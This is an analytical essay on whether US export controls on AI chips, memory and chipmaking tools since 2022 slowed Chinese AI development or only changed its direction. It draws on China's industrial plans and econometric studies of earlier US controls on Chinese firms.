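# Did US technology restrictions change the pace of Chinese AI development, or only its direction?

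## What the United States restricts, and what would count as a change of pace or direction

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and of the machines that make them. It uses export controls, which require a seller to get a government licence before sending a listed product or technology to a given country or buyer. The government often refuses these licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. The stated purpose of the first of these restrictions, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), was to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips, or to develop AI and supercomputers, for uses contrary to US interests, including weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance.

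Four years on, officials and scholars still disagree about how the controls affected Chinese AI. They differ partly over the evidence, but a good deal of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Some ask whether the controls delayed Chinese developers in reaching a given level of ability, others ask whether the controls changed how those developers work, and the two questions can have different answers.

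### Compute and the three controlled goods

A modern AI model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, the developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. In inference, the finished model calculates an answer to each request without changing the parameters. Both processes consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for computer graphics and games, suit this work better than ordinary processors because they perform many calculations in parallel.

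Compute is the amount of such calculation available to a developer, and it depends on the number of chips, their speed and the hours they run. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that large models' demand for compute doubles every six to ten months. In the AI Frontiers article *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, Miller (2025) traces the 2022 controls to US officials' interest in scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve as training runs grow. If that tendency held, a country without the best chips would struggle to keep up.

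Training and inference need different things from hardware. A large training run links thousands of chips for weeks, so how fast the chips exchange data matters as well as how fast they calculate. The hardware needed for inference grows with the number of users and the length of the answers, and fast memory often matters more than calculation speed. A country short of chips might therefore train a strong model but be unable to offer it to many people at once.

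The controls limit China's access to finished AI chips, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the machines used in chip factories. Most of the finished chips come from the US company Nvidia. HBM is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly enough to keep it busy. The most important machines are the lithography tools that project circuit patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and costs over $100 million apiece. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep these tools from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, so this restriction is older than the controls on AI chips. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a US Senate committee, considers the machines perhaps the most important item to restrict, because they would let China produce its own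 compute in the future rather than only buy finished chips now.

### The measures in order

- October 2022: BIS required licences for the strongest AI chips and for machines bound for advanced Chinese chip factories. It presumed that it would deny most applications.
- October 2023: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the chip thresholds with stricter ones and extended the licence requirement to further countries from which chips might reach China. It took effect on 17 November.
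- December 2024: BIS extended the controls to HBM. The limit, more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of memory package, generally catches every generation after HBM2.
- January 2025: BIS issued the "diffusion rule", which imposed worldwide licensing on advanced chips and controls on the parameters of closed models. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*.
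- May 2025: Two days before that deadline BIS said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it meanwhile, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* records.
- April 2025 to January 2026: The government blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip made for China, then allowed it in July. In December it agreed to sales of the stronger H200, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put H200 applications under case-by-case review.
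- November 2026: BIS extended the controls to remote access, the renting of chips that sit in a data centre in another country. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The withdrawal of the diffusion rule left it unclear whether the restrictions covered Chinese subsidiaries abroad. BIS had folded an older restriction on them into that rule and then stopped enforcing it, and Feith told the Senate that Chinese firms had apparently been getting Nvidia's newest chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May 2026 BIS stated that firms with headquarters in China need a licence wherever they are. The requirement dates from November 2023 and remains in force, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Treating the controls as absent before October 2022 and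 constant afterwards would miss changes in enforcement like this one.

### Where the thresholds fell

BIS measures a chip's power by what it now calls total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per operation)

The formula multiplies by 2 because each step contains a multiplication and an addition. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The 2023 rule added performance density, TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres.

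| Rule | Chips that need a licence for China | Nvidia chips above the line | Nvidia chips below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP of 4,800 or more, and a transfer rate to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more | A100, H100 | A800, H800 |
| October 2023, upper tier | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | A100, H100, A800, H800, H200 | H20, L20, L2 |
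| October 2023, lower tier | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | | H20, L20, L2 |

BIS created a licence exception for the lower tier, under which the seller notifies the agency before exporting to China and waits 25 days for a possible objection. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres fall outside both tiers if their TPP is under 4,800.

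The 2022 version was weak because it restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by designing chips that failed one. The A800 and H800 contain essentially the same silicon as the A100 and H100 but have a slower link to other chips. Nvidia also reduced the H800's performance on high-precision scientific arithmetic. BIS concluded that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" (quoted in a guide to the 2023 update by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University), and it dropped the transfer-rate test. For the first thirteen months, Chinese firms could therefore lawfully buy hardware nearly as good for training as the banned chips, so what they achieved with it is weak evidence of the effects of a real shortage.

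Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's B300, the strongest chip in their data, has 3.54 times the TPP of the best chip exportable under the 2022 thresholds and 23.6 times that of the best chip exportable under the stricter ones. Allowing exports of the H200 brings the ratio back to 3.54. These ratios compare single chips on TPP alone, which, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, leaves out the size and speed of memory. The H20, for example, calculates slowly enough to stay under the thresholds, but its fast memory makes it useful for large-scale inference.

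### Pace, direction and the counterfactual

Pace, as this subject requires the word, means when Chinese developers reach a given capability, compared with when they would have reached it without the restrictions. Let T₁ be the date on which they reach some capability with the controls in place, and T₀ the date on which they would have reached it had there been none. The effect on pace is

Δ = T₁ − T₀

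which is positive if the controls slowed China and negative if they quickened it. Anyone can look up T₁. Nobody can observe T₀, because it belongs to the counterfactual, the course that events would have taken had the United States not imposed the restrictions.

Direction means the methods, hardware, release policies and uses that Chinese developers pursue. Like pace, it has to be compared with what would have happened without the controls. A firm that switches from Nvidia's chips to those of Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, has changed direction because of the controls only if it would otherwise have stayed with Nvidia.

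A claim about pace also has to specify the capability. Miller judges that the controls significantly slowed the growth of Chinese chipmaking but did not seriously slow improvements in the quality of Chinese models. The estimated effect also depends on where the counterfactual starts. Miller's starts in 2019, when SMIC would have received its first EUV machine; a counterfactual that removes only the October 2022 rule leaves SMIC without one. Finally, we can hope to measure only the effect of the controls as officials enforced them. Feith cites an estimate that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total compute, so even a finding that the controls had little effect would not show that tighter ones would fail.

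### Four answers

Feith argues that the controls slowed China. Chinese AI companies openly complain that they have too few chips, smugglers go to great trouble to supply them, and Feith quotes an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. This is good evidence of a shortage but weaker evidence about pace, because it does not show that the shortage delayed Chinese models.

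Others think the controls sped up Chinese progress. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a January 2025 Brookings Institution commentary, which argued that they "may actually be accelerating" it by forcing engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. This is plausible, but firms with plenty of chips also have reason to develop efficient methods, which let them train larger models on the same budget. The controls increased the pace only if Chinese engineers would otherwise have found these methods later or not at all, and if the gain outweighed the loss of chips.

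A third group says that the controls redirected Chinese work. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) associate the controls with a shift towards open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, and towards research on saving compute. They report only an association, and they leave open how much the controls also changed the pace.

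The last answer is that the controls hardly mattered beside China's own plans. Few people defend this view in full. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) comes close, arguing that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI because smuggling undermines them and because the policy rests on an outdated, hardware-centred view of AI. That is a reason to expect a small effect, but it does not show that Beijing had already settled its course. Feith offers support for that idea when he says that Beijing's drive for self-reliance long predates the chip controls, though he uses the point to deny that the controls caused the drive.

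The first two answers can't both be true for the same capability and counterfactual, because Δ has a single sign. The controls may well have had opposing effects, with fewer chips delaying a model and better methods bringing it forward, but the net effect is still a delay, a gain or little change. Both camps could be right only if they meant different capabilities or different periods.

A change of direction can come with a slower, faster or unchanged pace. Engineers may lose time if they spend a year adapting their software to Huawei's chips, or gain some if they find a cheaper training method, and they have changed direction in both cases. Only the strong form of the last answer, that China would have done the same things at the same time anyway, rules out a change of direction.

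### What a researcher can compare

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the restrictions, so the simplest approach is to compare what Chinese developers did before and after a measure. But other things changed too. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rule, and AI developers everywhere altered their plans. Buyers also act ahead of rules they expect. BIS wrote in its 2023 rule that one reason it refused a six-month delay in 2022 was that the delay would have let Chinese users acquire key machines and stockpile parts. Stockpiles make before-and-after comparisons harder, because a firm can keep using old chips long after controls begin.

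A second approach compares Chinese firms that a measure hit with similar firms that it did not, which removes the effect of anything that influenced all Chinese firms alike. The Entity List suits this approach because it names specific organisations that may not receive controlled US technology without a licence from BIS. But BIS does not pick names at random. In October 2022 it tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations, several of which it had listed for their part in supercomputing or military work, and such organisations may already have been on a different path. Unlisted firms may also change their behaviour for fear of being listed next. The method hardly works for the chip controls, which apply to the whole country and leave no unaffected group of Chinese AI developers.

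That leaves the comparison between China and the US frontier, meaning the most capable models available at a given date. Its usual measure is the capability lag, the time between a US model reaching a level of measured performance and a Chinese model reaching the same level. If T_US is the date of the US model, then

lag = T₁ − T_US = Δ + (T₀ − T_US)

The term in brackets is the lag that China would have had without any controls, which no one knows. A steady lag could mean that the controls did nothing, or that they kept China from catching up. Jin and colleagues combine this comparison with the first by comparing the change in Chinese developers' activity around US policy events with the change among US developers. This removes the effect of worldwide trends, but not of events that affected only one of the two countries.

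The lag between US and Chinese models also depends on when the US models arrive, which the controls may change. Controls may speed up US development by leaving more chips for American buyers, or slow it by costing Nvidia sales that would have paid for research. Chinese developers also learn from American ones, through published work and through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The lag can therefore be small even when Chinese developers have a severe shortage of chips.

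## China's plans for chips and AI before October 2022

Chinese officials were planning a home-grown chip industry and world leadership in AI years before the United States restricted AI chips. These plans are an obvious guide to what China would have attempted without the controls. They are also the basis of the "existing trajectory" argument, that China's push for self-sufficiency after 2022 continued a course it had already chosen. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, uses this argument to defend the controls, as Feith does, and adds that the controls make Beijing's plans much harder to carry out.

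### The chip plans of 2014 and 2015

Chinese governments have drawn up chip plans since the 1950s, mostly with poor results. In *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, VerWey (2019) blames badly directed state money and a shortage of skilled people. In 2006 the government began a national campaign for "indigenous innovation" and less reliance on foreign technology (Dohmen, 2025, *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*).

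China's present effort to develop its chip industry dates from June 2014, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines for the industry. It also announced a leading group of senior officials and a national investment fund, as China Daily (2014) reported. The fund, known as the Big Fund, was planned at 120 billion yuan, about $19 billion, according to DIGITIMES. Part of the motive was commercial, since China had spent $232.2 billion on imported chips in 2013, more than it spent on foreign oil. Security was also a motive by then, about eight years before the US controls on AI chips. DigiChina's *Chips for China I* finds that official documents began to link the chip industry to national security in 2013 and 2014.

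In May 2015 the State Council issued Made in China 2025, a plan to upgrade ten manufacturing industries. According to the plan, China's core technologies and high-end equipment were "highly dependent on foreign countries" (CSET translation, *Made in China 2025*, 2022). In September 2015 an advisory committee led by a vice premier added a roadmap with figures for chips. In 2017 the State Council published a national plan for AI.

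| Document | Goal for 2020 | Goal for 2025 | Goal for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip guidelines (2014) | Large-scale production at 16/14 nm | None | Main parts of the industry at the advanced international level |
| Made in China 2025 (2015) | 40% of core components and key materials from domestic sources | 70% | None |
| Chip roadmap (2015) | Domestic output worth 49% of domestic chip demand | None | 75% |
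| AI plan (2017) | AI in step with advanced levels abroad; core industry above 150 billion yuan | Some technologies world-leading; above 400 billion yuan | China the main world centre of AI innovation; above 1 trillion yuan |

The nanometre (nm) figures label generations of manufacturing process, and smaller numbers mean newer generations. Triolo notes in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that BIS set its October 2022 threshold for advanced logic chips, which perform calculations, at 16/14 nm. The United States therefore restricted machines for the generation that the State Council had hoped to master by 2020.

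The 70 per cent goal in Trade Remedies Service's *Made in China 2025* applies to basic components and materials across manufacturing, though writers often cite it as a target for chips. The chip figures come from the roadmap and were less ambitious, with 75 per cent not due until 2030.

The roadmap matters to the argument that China was already on this path because it anticipated much of what came later. According to CSET's translation, *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2020), the committee listed EUV lithography machines among the equipment China should develop and proposed expanding the chip fund or setting up second and third ones. China therefore aimed to develop its own EUV machine before the United States began pressing the Netherlands to withhold Dutch ones.

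### The AI plan and the 14th Five-Year Plan

In the 2017 plan, the State Council claimed that China ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents and led in speech and image recognition, but admitted that China lacked major original results in core algorithms and high-end chips. Its remedies included research on processors for neural networks, the type of program behind modern AI. It also made "Open-Source and Open" one of four basic principles (full text in DigiChina's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, 2017). Another principle let companies choose their own technical methods.

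However, the plan is a poor guide to pace. It covered swarm intelligence, brain-inspired computing, quantum computing and many other fields, and natural language processing was one of eight "key general technologies". It set no date for anything like a modern chatbot, which did not yet exist. We can't infer from a goal of world leadership by 2030 whether a Chinese developer would have matched a particular US model in 2023 or in 2025 without the controls. Governments also miss targets, as China did with its chip plans.

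The 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, more closely matched what Chinese developers have since done. In it, the government made self-reliance in science and technology a "strategic support" for national development, in CSET's translation. For AI, it promised dedicated chips and open-source platforms such as deep learning frameworks, the software developers use to build and train models. For chips, it promised research on design tools, key equipment and materials. In a separate passage, it promised to support open-source communities, improve the law on open-source intellectual property, and encourage companies to publish software code and hardware designs.

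The Chinese government committed itself to openness in AI in 2017 and again in 2021. It did not foresee the open-weight models of later years in any detail, since publishing code is different from publishing a model's trained parameters. But anyone who attributes the openness of those models to the 2022 controls has to show that it went beyond what this policy and the firms' own interests would have produced.

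### How far China had got by 2022

China made slow progress towards producing its own chips. Shen's *China to fall far short of IC self-sufficiency goal by 2025* reports estimates from the research firm IC Insights that production in China was worth 15.9 per cent of the country's chip market in 2020, up from 10.2 per cent in 2010. For 2021 the firm put the share at 16.7 per cent. That share includes output from the Chinese factories of foreign companies such as Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC. Companies with headquarters in China supplied only 6.6 per cent of the market.

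These shares are not directly comparable with the roadmap's. The committee put domestic output at 41 per cent of demand in 2015, far above any share IC Insights measured, so it must have counted more broadly. It may have included the sales of firms that design or package chips as well as those of the factories. By either measure, China still bought most of its chips from foreign companies.

Provincial and city funds alone had raised $80 billion since 2014, according to an industry estimate cited by VerWey, so a lack of money was not the main problem. But VerWey also describes funds that duplicated one another's work and inflated the value of their investments. Rhodium Group lists two major failures. Wuhan Hongxin, which had promised to start with 14 nm chips and hired a former TSMC executive to run it, turned out to be a fraud and collapsed in 2020. Tsinghua Unigroup, backed by tens of billions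 in state capital, defaulted on a bond.

IC Insights expected the share to reach 19.4 per cent in 2025, a gain of less than one percentage point a year. A forecast like this, made before October 2022, is about the closest thing we have to a published counterfactual for Chinese chipmaking. It gives a rough idea of what an informed observer expected without the 2022 rules, though not without any US restrictions, since the United States had already acted against Huawei and SMIC had already failed to get its EUV machine.

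AI research was much stronger. According to Dohmen, the number of highly cited papers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's largest research organisation, more than doubled between 2012 and 2022, and its institutes led the world on that measure. The count covers all of science and engineering, but computing and automation was the academy's largest subfield in industrial technology.

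Chinese groups were also building large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text. In 2021 Huawei and its partners trained PanGu-α, a Chinese-language model with up to 200 billion parameters, on Huawei's own chips. In August 2022 a team at Tsinghua University released GLM-130B, a 130-billion-parameter model trained on Nvidia A100s, and let others download its parameters. It beat GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020, on several English-language tests. By that rough comparison, Chinese models were a little over two years behind American ones before the chip controls began in October 2022.

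### ZTE and Huawei

Huawei had a particular reason to use its own chips, because the United States had been restricting its supplies since 2019. The first shock, however, came in April 2018, when BIS banned US companies for seven years from supplying ZTE, another Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. BIS had found that ZTE broke a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended so heavily on US parts that it stopped its main operations within weeks. BIS lifted the ban in July, after ZTE agreed to pay a large penalty.

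In May 2019 BIS put Huawei on the Entity List. The following month it added Sugon, a supercomputer maker, and Hygon, a processor designer. Huawei could still design its own chips and have TSMC make them in Taiwan, so in May 2020 BIS extended its rules to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with US tools or software. Nearly every advanced factory uses US tools or software, so Huawei could no longer avoid the restrictions by having its chips made abroad. BIS widened the rule again in August 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei the next month.

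After these measures, dependence on US suppliers, which planning documents had already noted as a weakness, could shut down a large company. The Council on Foreign Relations finds that the 14th Five-Year Plan shows growing urgency about protecting China from external vulnerabilities. Li Yizhong, a former industry minister, spoke of raising the domestic share of key components from about a third to 40 per cent by 2020 and 75 per cent by 2025, which the South China Morning Post took as preparation for a technology war with the United States. Yet Li's figures are barely higher than the 2015 targets of 40 and 70 per cent. On this evidence, the early measures made an existing goal more urgent but did not change it much.

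October 2022 is therefore a poor starting date for measuring the effect of US restrictions as a whole. Suppose a Chinese company began looking for domestic suppliers in 2019 because of what had happened to Huawei. Comparing its purchases before and after October 2022 would treat that search as normal behaviour and so understate the restrictions' overall effect, though it could still give a fair estimate of what the 2022 rule added. Similarly, the 14th Five-Year Plan shows that China had committed itself to self-reliance before the AI chip controls, but not that it would have done so in the same terms if the United States had not acted against ZTE and Huawei.

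### What was new after October 2022

The largest new commitment was the third phase of the Big Fund. The government set it up in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) from 19 investors (Zhang, *China Sets Up Largest of Three Chip-Focused Big Funds With USD47.5 Billion*, 2024). Six large state banks promised 114 billion yuan of this. The total exceeded the first two phases combined (MNI, *China Establishes National Fund For Integrated Circuit*, 2024).

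The fund had also grown quickly before. Its second phase, in 2019, had about 204 billion yuan, about 70 per cent more than the 120 billion planned for the first, and the third phase was larger than the second by about the same percentage. (The first phase eventually raised about 139 billion, which makes the earlier increase smaller.) The phases came at five-year intervals, which is consistent with the programme's advisers having proposed a second and third fund in 2015. The controls may have made the third phase larger, but its existence and timing are weak evidence of their influence. Beijing also faced other foreign pressure. The journalist Pan pointed out that the third phase was roughly the size of the $53 billion in chip incentives that the United States had approved for its own industry in 2022.

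Official purchasing rules became stricter, but this too began before the US rule of October 2022. In the 14th Five-Year Plan, the government promised to use its procurement to support innovative products and to insure buyers against the risks of newly developed Chinese equipment. In September 2022 it reportedly told state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027, and in December 2023 it directed government offices towards approved lists of "safe and reliable" processors and operating systems. The October rule cannot have caused the September order, which came first, although the US treatment of Huawei may have.

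The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is more about using AI than advancing its frontier. The State Council called for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It had wanted AI in factories, hospitals and cities since 2017, so the new elements were the numbers and deadlines. By then, the abilities of ChatGPT and its Chinese rivals were reason enough for such a policy, with or without US controls. The Congressional Research Service (2026) likewise treats Made in China 2025 as part of a continuous series of plans that extends to the 15th Five-Year Plan.

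*The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes a bigger change. It argues that the government had put most of its money into chip factories because it assumed Western technology would remain available, and turned to domestic research only in response to the controls. This may well be right about the balance of spending, but the 2015 roadmap and the 14th Five-Year Plan both gave prominence to research on chipmaking equipment, so any shift was one of emphasis.

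### A state wish or a commercial need

The strongest argument that the controls changed something is about customers. Dohmen agrees that the self-sufficiency drive is older than the controls, but argues that companies at each stage had commercial reasons to ignore the government's plan. Chinese chip factories preferred foreign machines because they were better and more reliable. Chinese designers preferred factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and Chinese buyers preferred chips from Nvidia.

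Subsidies did little to change this. The Big Fund could help a domestic supplier grow or lower its prices, but most customers bought the better foreign product as long as it remained on sale. Export controls take that product away, or add the cost and risk of smuggling, so customers turn to the domestic supplier even though its product is no better. The supplier then has demanding users and revenue to spend on research. VerWey credits part of Japan's earlier success in chips to companies that made them for their own products and could quickly tell their engineers what was wrong, whereas China's state-owned firms made chips that few customers wanted. If VerWey is right, the Chinese plans had most lacked customers.

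FDD's point that Beijing started the drive long before the controls does not answer this argument, because a government can want something for decades and make little progress until private firms want it too. Dohmen explains how the controls could have sped up domestic chipmaking but does not measure whether they did. Triolo writes that they have "demonstrably accelerated" the development of Chinese alternatives, but growth after 2022 does not prove acceleration, because IC Insights expected some growth anyway. The government could also have created part of the demand itself, and had begun to do so with its order to state-owned companies.

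FDD's reply is stronger on supply. The controls that send customers to Chinese chipmakers also deny those chipmakers advanced lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory and design software, so a factory may have more orders than ever and be unable to fill them. Whether Chinese chipmaking ends up ahead of or behind where it would otherwise have been depends on whether the added demand or the restricted supply has the larger effect, and that may change as Chinese toolmakers improve. The immediate effect on AI developers is clearer, because a company that has to buy domestic chips gets less compute for its money until those chips are as good as Nvidia's.

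## What earlier US controls did to innovation in Chinese firms

Dohmen argues that controls give Chinese companies a commercial reason to turn to domestic technology. Economists can test this argument on measures the United States took before October 2022, and they have looked most closely at a 2007 rule on products with military uses and at the Entity List. Chinese firms that lost access to US products under the 2007 rule did more research and filed more patents than similar firms. By contrast, a World Bank study found that firms BIS put on the Entity List filed fewer and less influential patents, though other researchers report gains or no change.

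### The 2007 rule on products with military uses

In June 2007 BIS issued the rule known as the China Military Catch-All Rule. It required US exporters to get a licence for certain products with both civilian and military uses if they knew, or should have known, that the buyer would put them to military use in China. Many exporters could not work out a Chinese customer's ties to the military and avoided any sale that might get them into trouble, so the rule also affected civilian buyers.

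Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, took advantage of how BIS drafted the rule. The draft of July 2006 covered 77 product codes from the international customs classification. After public comments and a review, BIS dropped 18 of them and controlled the other 59. The dropped products make a better comparison than Chinese imports in general, because US officials had at first considered them sensitive too. Liu and colleagues therefore compared firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported only dropped ones, using data that ran to 2013. Their regression is

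y_fct = β(Treat_f × Post_t) + θ_f + θ_ct + X_f δ_t + ε_fct

Here y is an outcome, such as the number of patents, for firm f in county c and year t. Treat is 1 for importers of controlled products and 0 for the comparison firms, and Post is 1 from 2007 onwards. θ_f removes lasting differences between firms, and θ_ct removes changes that affected a whole county in a given year. X_f δ_t allows for different trends among firms that were initially growing faster or patenting more, and ε is the unexplained remainder. β is the extra change from 2007 onwards among firms that had relied on controlled products.

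The rule reduced trade. Importers of controlled products became 18.2 percentage points less likely to buy them from the United States, and the value of those purchases fell by 89.5 per cent. Their total imports of the same products fell by 55.4 per cent, so other foreign suppliers filled only part of the gap. Meanwhile, the firms did more research of their own.

| Outcome | Share of firms with any, before 2007 | Change in that share | Change in amount |
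|---|---|---|---|
| R&D spending | 32% | +3.6 points | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | 12% | +2.8 points | +41.3% |
| Patents related to controlled products | 2% | +1.1 points | +65.1% |
| Other patents | 12% | +2.9 points | +41.6% |
| Inventors named on patents | 14% | +2.3 points | +30.4% |
| Domestic suppliers' related patents | 2% | +4.4 points | +361% |

The last row concerns Chinese companies that sold the controlled kinds of product to the affected importers. Their 361 per cent increase was from a low base, with related patents rising from about 0.02 per firm per year to about 0.09. Still, the pattern fits Dohmen's argument well. The importers innovated in many fields, as if they were redesigning their products around what they could no longer buy, while the suppliers' extra patents were concentrated in the controlled technologies.

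The comparison is imperfect because BIS did not choose the 18 dropped products at random. It gave most weight to military usefulness, then to the volume of US exports and to whether other countries sold the product. Electrical machinery, which includes semiconductors, was the largest group of controlled products, while optical and surgical instruments were prominent among the dropped ones. Hayakawa and Yang (2025) note in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* that Chinese makers of computers and telecommunications equipment took part in a patent boom from 2007 to 2011, and that some of this patenting was strategic. Part of the apparent effect may therefore reflect an electronics boom that would have happened anyway.

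Liu and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching firms of similar size, industry and research record. The gains in patents and inventors remained, but the rise in R&D spending was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. With another method, which needed a smaller sample, the amount of R&D spending and the numbers of related patents and inventors rose significantly, but total patents did not. The increases in related patents and inventors appear in all three analyses, so they deserve more confidence than the better-known 49.1 per cent rise in R&D spending. That figure is also weaker because about two thirds of the firms reported no R&D in a typical year before 2007, and with so many zeros the size of a percentage change depends partly on the formula used to calculate it.

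The supplier result needs more caution. Liu and colleagues identified suppliers from tax invoices, which were available only from 2014, and assumed that the same companies had supplied the same customers earlier. A company that developed a substitute after 2007 and won customers with it would count as a supplier from the start, which would exaggerate the response.

The affected importers also had 3.4 per cent lower sales and 5.7 per cent less capital than they would otherwise have had. *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* (Blanding and Wen, 2026) presents the research as a warning that export controls may backfire, but the original paper leaves open whether the extra innovation lasted or made the firms much more productive.

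### Patents at firms on the Entity List

*Technological Decoupling?*, the World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), identified 182 firms on the Entity List in an international patent database and estimated the effect of listings made between 2013 and 2019. Because these firms patented far more than the average Chinese company, the study matched each one with firms in the same sector that had been patenting for about as long, had a similar stock of patents and had filed a similar number the year before. It then weighted the comparison firms so that the two groups had nearly the same averages. The regression resembles the one for the 2007 rule, but it controls for whatever affected a whole sector in a given year rather than a whole county.

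After the US listed them, firms filed 9.9 per cent fewer patents than the comparison group. When Cao and colleagues weighted patents by how often later patents cited them, the fall was 14.0 per cent, which suggests that quality also declined. The fall in high-technology patents became larger two years after listing, so it does not look like a brief disruption.

*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025) traces the decline in patenting to lost collaboration with US inventors. Among unlisted firms, patenting was more closely associated with having US co-inventors than with having European or Asian ones. Firms worked with fewer US inventors after BIS listed them. The paper's 2024 version attributes the decline entirely to firms that had US partners before listing, while the 2025 revision attributes it primarily to them. Firms without earlier US partners filed somewhat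 more patents after listing, mainly because more of them filed at least one.

This is good evidence of which firms suffered, but it is less clear why they did. A Chinese company with US co-inventors probably also bought more US components and software than other firms. Losing those would hurt it too, and the regression cannot easily separate that effect from the effect of losing its co-inventors.

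The 9.9 per cent may be too low. Cao and colleagues found that unlisted Chinese firms also filed fewer patents after BIS listed an important firm in their technology field. Some of these firms probably resemble those in the comparison group, and if that group declined too, measuring against it understates the damage. The effects also spread along chains of citations. Patenting fell in fields that build on the sanctioned technologies and rose modestly in fields that the sanctioned technologies build on. This rise is consistent with what happened to domestic suppliers after 2007, even though the two studies' results differ for the firms that the controls hit directly.

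### Studies that find more research

Several other studies of the Entity List report gains. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) studied companies traded on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and found that being put on the Entity List increased both patent applications and R&D. The effect was concentrated in firms facing stiff competition or high costs. The paper treats listing as random because firms can hardly predict it, but BIS may still have had good reasons for choosing those firms. Hayakawa and Yang found that more productive and more heavily subsidised firms were more likely to be listed, and such firms might have increased their patenting anyway.

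There is also a problem with R&D intensity, the ratio of a firm's R&D spending to its assets or sales, which many of these studies use. Suppose a firm spends 10 million yuan on R&D and has assets of 200 million. If the assets shrink to 188 million, intensity rises from 5 to 5.3 per cent without any extra research. Hayakawa and Yang found much the same in practice. Using traded firms from 2015 to 2022 and matching listed firms with similar unlisted ones, they estimated that total assets fell by about 6 per cent in the first year on the list, while R&D spending did not change significantly. (A second method found no significant change in either.)

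This casts doubt on *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, which reports that listing increased R&D intensity by 16.58 per cent the following year. A 6 per cent fall in assets would raise intensity by only a little over 6 per cent, so it would not explain the whole increase, but a fall in sales could. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) estimates that listing reduced revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and assets by 36 per cent. A firm that lost 58 per cent of its revenue and kept its R&D budget unchanged would more than double its ratio of R&D to sales.

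Albertson and colleagues, of the US research organisation MITRE, cover both private and publicly traded companies and follow them for several years. This may explain why they find much larger losses than the first-year losses in Hayakawa and Yang's study. They also conclude that being put on the list generally does not drive firms out of business. But they had enough data for only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the list, and they required at least three years of accounts after a firm was added. Any firm that collapsed sooner was left out of the sample, so their conclusion about survival is not very reliable.

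State support probably kept research going at some of these companies. Hayakawa and Yang found that government subsidies to listed firms rose by about 23 per cent. The extra subsidies went mainly to firms whose licence applications BIS presumed it would deny, while firms whose applications it decided case by case built up inventories. Listing may therefore have harmed firms even where R&D spending did not change, because subsidies and stockpiles could have hidden the damage. Hayakawa and Yang doubt that the government could keep up such subsidies as the list grows.

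US sanctions raised R&D investment in the affected high-technology sectors by 52.9 per cent, according to a study by Chinese researchers of nearly 1,000 companies between 2010 and 2020, reported in Chen's *US sanctions boost China's R&D investment and output in some hi-tech fields*. The study also found that innovation became considerably more expensive, so some of the extra money may have bought results that firms could previously have had for less.

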